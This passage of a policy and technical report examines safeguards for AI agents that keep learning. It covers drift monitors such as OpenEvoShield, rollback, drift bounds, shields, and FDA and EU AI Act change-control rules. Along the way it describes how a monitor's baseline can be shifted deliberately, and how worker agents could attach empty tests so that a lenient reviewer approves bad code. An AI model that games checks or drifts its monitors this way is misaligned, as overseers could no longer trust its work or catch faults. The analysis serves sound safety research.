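A 100-round simulation tested *OpenEvoShield* against attacks that stayed the same for the first 30 rounds, included new variants over the next 40, and included entirely new categories in the last 30. On one benchmark, the share of attacks that succeeded against *OpenEvoShield* rose from 20.1% in the first stage to 24.5% in the second, while the share that succeeded against the strongest fixed defence rose from 23.3% to 45.8%. In the last stage, *OpenEvoShield* detected 61.8% of the new attacks, compared with 3.1% for the fixed defence. *OpenEvoShield*'s false-alarm rate rose from 3.5% to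 4.8% over the whole simulation.

These figures need independent confirmation. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its attached checklist describes a different system, PropGuard. The attack classifiers also learn from correct labels in every round, and a company would not normally have those labels during use.

The published procedure does not test whether a change in normal behaviour is acceptable. It moves the centre before checking whether the round contains an attack, and moves it faster when it detects more drift. In one example, *α* rose to 0.00038 after some agents received new tools. The main protection is that the centre moves slowly.

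Under this formula, if behaviour drifts at a steady speed, the centre eventually follows it at a distance of speed ÷ *α*. Behaviour stays inside the normal region as long as that distance is less than the region's radius. With *α* at 0.0001, behaviour can move by one radius every 10,000 rounds without ever leaving the region. A busy team could complete that many rounds in a day if every action counted as one. A test of 100 rounds is too short to reveal the problem.

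By the same arithmetic, the centre covers only about 1% of the distance to a new kind of normal behaviour over 100 rounds, or 4% at the faster rate of 0.00038. Yet removing the component that updates the centre raised the false-alarm rate in the last stage to 14.5%. That component also contains a language model that scores the agents' messages, and those scores may explain more of the reported benefit than the moving centre does.

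An attacker could move the centre deliberately. Kloft and Laskov (2010) showed in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* that carefully chosen inputs can shift a monitor of this general kind away from its starting point unless outside constraints limit the attacker.

A company can check for both sudden and gradual changes in agents' behaviour by using two baselines, one that adapts during use and one fixed at the last approved test. The adaptive baseline is used to detect sudden changes, while the fixed one is used to measure how far behaviour has moved in total. Monitoring against the fixed baseline will also raise alarms about harmless changes, so someone has to decide whether to approve a new baseline. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a monitor for language-model agents, has a partial version of this safeguard. Users mark its alerts as right or wrong, and it uses their answers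 to propose changes to its reference examples. It then tests the old and proposed examples against each other. This test helps only if its cases do not drift along with the agents.

### Limiting what agents learn and do

Companies can also limit change directly, for example by holding back each update until it passes a test, using it for only part of the work at first, and restoring the old version if results get worse. If the four coding agents write 40 notes a day, the company could test them as one batch each night. This requires far fewer tests than testing each note separately, but a useful lesson may take a day to reach the agents.

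A partial release also needs heavy checking. Suppose the updated agents handle 1,000 of 10,000 daily actions and people check 1% of those 1,000. CUSUM would then take about 70 days to detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 3%. If people checked all 1,000, it would take less than a day.

Restoring an old version of an agent can fail if its partners have changed since then. In the left-or-right game, two agents that have both learned to choose right earn 1 per round. If the operator restores only one of them to an old version that chooses left, both earn 0. In the coding team, the other agents may have copied the harmful note, so the company may have to restore the whole team and its shared memory, which would also discard useful lessons.

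Rolling back an unfinished task is easier. When a check flagged a run, Dubey returned the agent to the last step where it had gathered facts and had it continue from there. This repaired 45% of failures, compared with 16% for sampling again. Rolling back works best before the agent has sent its results to others, and it doesn't remove anything the agent has learned from earlier tasks.

Drift bounds would require a system to stay within a measured distance of the version that testers approved. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez suggests automatic retesting when a system moves too far. But a bound restricts good changes as well as bad ones, so a reviewer that has become better at finding faults may also need retesting.

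Bounds on individual actions have to be very tight to guarantee much about a whole task. Suppose that in every situation, the probability of any set of actions may differ by at most *ε* from its probability under the tested policy. Over a task of *T* steps, the probability of failure can then change by as much as *T* × *ε*. For a task of 50 steps, keeping the increase to at most one percentage point requires an *ε* of no more than 0.0002. If four agents each take 50 steps and all of them learn, the limit falls to 0.00005, and no ordinary test could confirm that the agents stay within either limit.

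A more practical bound would apply to one behaviour. For example, the company could require the reviewer to reject between 85% and 95% of a fixed set of untested changes. This would catch the reviewer whose rejection rate fell to 40%. But the check is reliable only if the workers still submit changes like those in the test set. If they learn to attach tests that check nothing, the reviewer can stay within the bound and still approve bad code.

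Barez also suggests checking inside the model after each update to see whether the mechanisms behind its refusals are still intact. This could reveal a problem before the model's behaviour changes, but he says the necessary tools do not yet exist. This check would also work less well for agents that learn through notes, because their weights stay the same.

Update logs record what an agent learned and when. They help a company find the cause of a change and decide how far to roll back. They can't help stop a harmful update unless someone reads them in time. At 40 notes a day, the coding team would produce 1,200 a month. One agent's log also gives an incomplete account if its partners' updates are missing, as they probably would be for agents from another company.

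Another approach is to separate stable parts, which contain safety behaviour, from parts that can learn. Barez notes that nothing in current models separates the weights responsible for safety from those responsible for ability. The main drawback of this approach is that the stable part can't learn from its mistakes. The approach also assumes that the partners can't make the frozen behaviour ineffective, as the workers could with their empty tests.

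The contractive update rules described in the previous section are another option, but they make early experience fade, including useful experience. They also make copies more alike without making them safer, so if every copy receives the same misleading feedback, they may all learn the same bad habit.

The effect of a contractive update rule also depends strongly on an agent's partners. Suppose that at every update, each of two agents keeps 90% of its own deviation from tested behaviour and adds 20% of its partner's. Each agent's deviation would shrink if its partner stayed at the tested behaviour. But if both start with a deviation of 1, each has a deviation of 1.1 after one update and about 2.6 after ten.

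A shield blocks any action that could lead to a state its designers have defined as unsafe. A reference monitor for assigned scope looks up who owns a resource, but a shield must also predict what may happen next, which requires a model of the environment, including the partners. If designers assume that partners might do anything, the shield will block many harmless actions. If they assume that the reviewer catches serious faults, the shield may let a worker submit risky code, which becomes dangerous once the reviewer grows lenient. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that the mathematics behind shields does not transfer cleanly to general-purpose models, where nobody can list every possible state and harm.

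Pacchiardi and colleagues also propose limiting how much experience a system can accumulate before its future behaviour becomes too hard to predict. "Circuit-breakers" would pause or reverse learning when a monitor detects trouble. Both measures sacrifice some improvement, and false alarms would interrupt useful learning. Kloft and Laskov mention attackers who send nonsense to trigger so many false alarms that the operator turns the monitor off. When one agent is paused, its partners can still learn to exploit its weaknesses.

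### Approving changes in advance

Regulators face a similar choice about learning systems. Requiring a new approval after every update would make learning impractical, but without any further approvals, the system may soon differ from the one they approved. US medical-device law and the EU AI Act both allow developers to describe future changes before the initial approval, which then covers those changes.

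In December 2022, the US Congress authorised predetermined change control plans for medical devices in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve such a plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without submitting the new application they would otherwise require. The device must be safe and effective without those changes.

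The FDA set out its recommendations in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which it finalised in December 2024. The guidance is not legally binding. It divides a plan into three parts:

1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the planned changes and says whether software or people will put them into effect. It also says whether they will apply to every device or differ between places or patients.
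2. **Modification protocol.** The manufacturer explains how it will manage data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It sets the standards that each change must meet.
3. **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer compares the device with and without each change and weighs the benefits and risks. It also considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together.

For example, the maker of a program that finds tumours in scans could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The maker would specify the test images and the minimum accuracy in advance, and release only versions that reached it. This is a staged update in which an outside regulator approves the test.

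The guidance recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test and that keep the device within its intended use. Planned retraining fits this description well, but an agent that writes notes after every patient fits less well because nobody can specify the notes in advance. The manufacturer might have to hold the notes back and approve them in batches.

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit, to pass a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. In some cases the provider does this assessment itself. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn, however, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

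Article 15(4) adds a duty for systems that continue to learn. Their providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and they must address any such feedback loops. Suppose a hiring system learns from the records of employees hired on its recommendation. If it wrongly rejects one group of applicants, it will get no evidence that they would have done well. The provider would have to address this loop even if every individual update passed its test.

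These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a use that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Neither the FDA's guidance nor these two articles mention groups of agents that reassign roles. This omission matters if a team of agents reads medical scans or assesses job applicants, because the rules could then apply. A team of coding agents would usually fall outside both sets of rules, because it is not a medical device and coding is not on the EU's high-risk list.

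If one manufacturer sells the whole team as a single device, it could try to include role changes in its FDA plan, for example by specifying that a second agent can replace the first as checker after passing a particular test. However, eight agents and five roles allow 390,625 assignments, and the plan is meant for a limited number of specific changes. The manufacturer would probably have to approve a few assignments and prevent the planner from using the rest. The guidance's request to assess the combined effect of changes would be useful here, because two updates may be safe separately but unsafe together.

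Under the EU Act, a provider could similarly describe planned role changes in its documentation. The special rule in Article 43(4) refers to systems that continue to learn, so it does not clearly apply to frozen agents that only swap roles. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification may still help the provider, because it covers only changes not foreseen or planned in the first assessment. The rule for planned changes is unlikely to cover a role change that gives the system a new purpose, such as moving an agent from answering applicants' questions to ranking applicants.

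Both approaches work less well when the agents come from different companies. If a supplier updates its reviewer, another company's worker may behave differently without being modified itself. Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors from interaction with other systems. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. Neither article requires the supplier to tell the worker's provider about the update before it takes effect.
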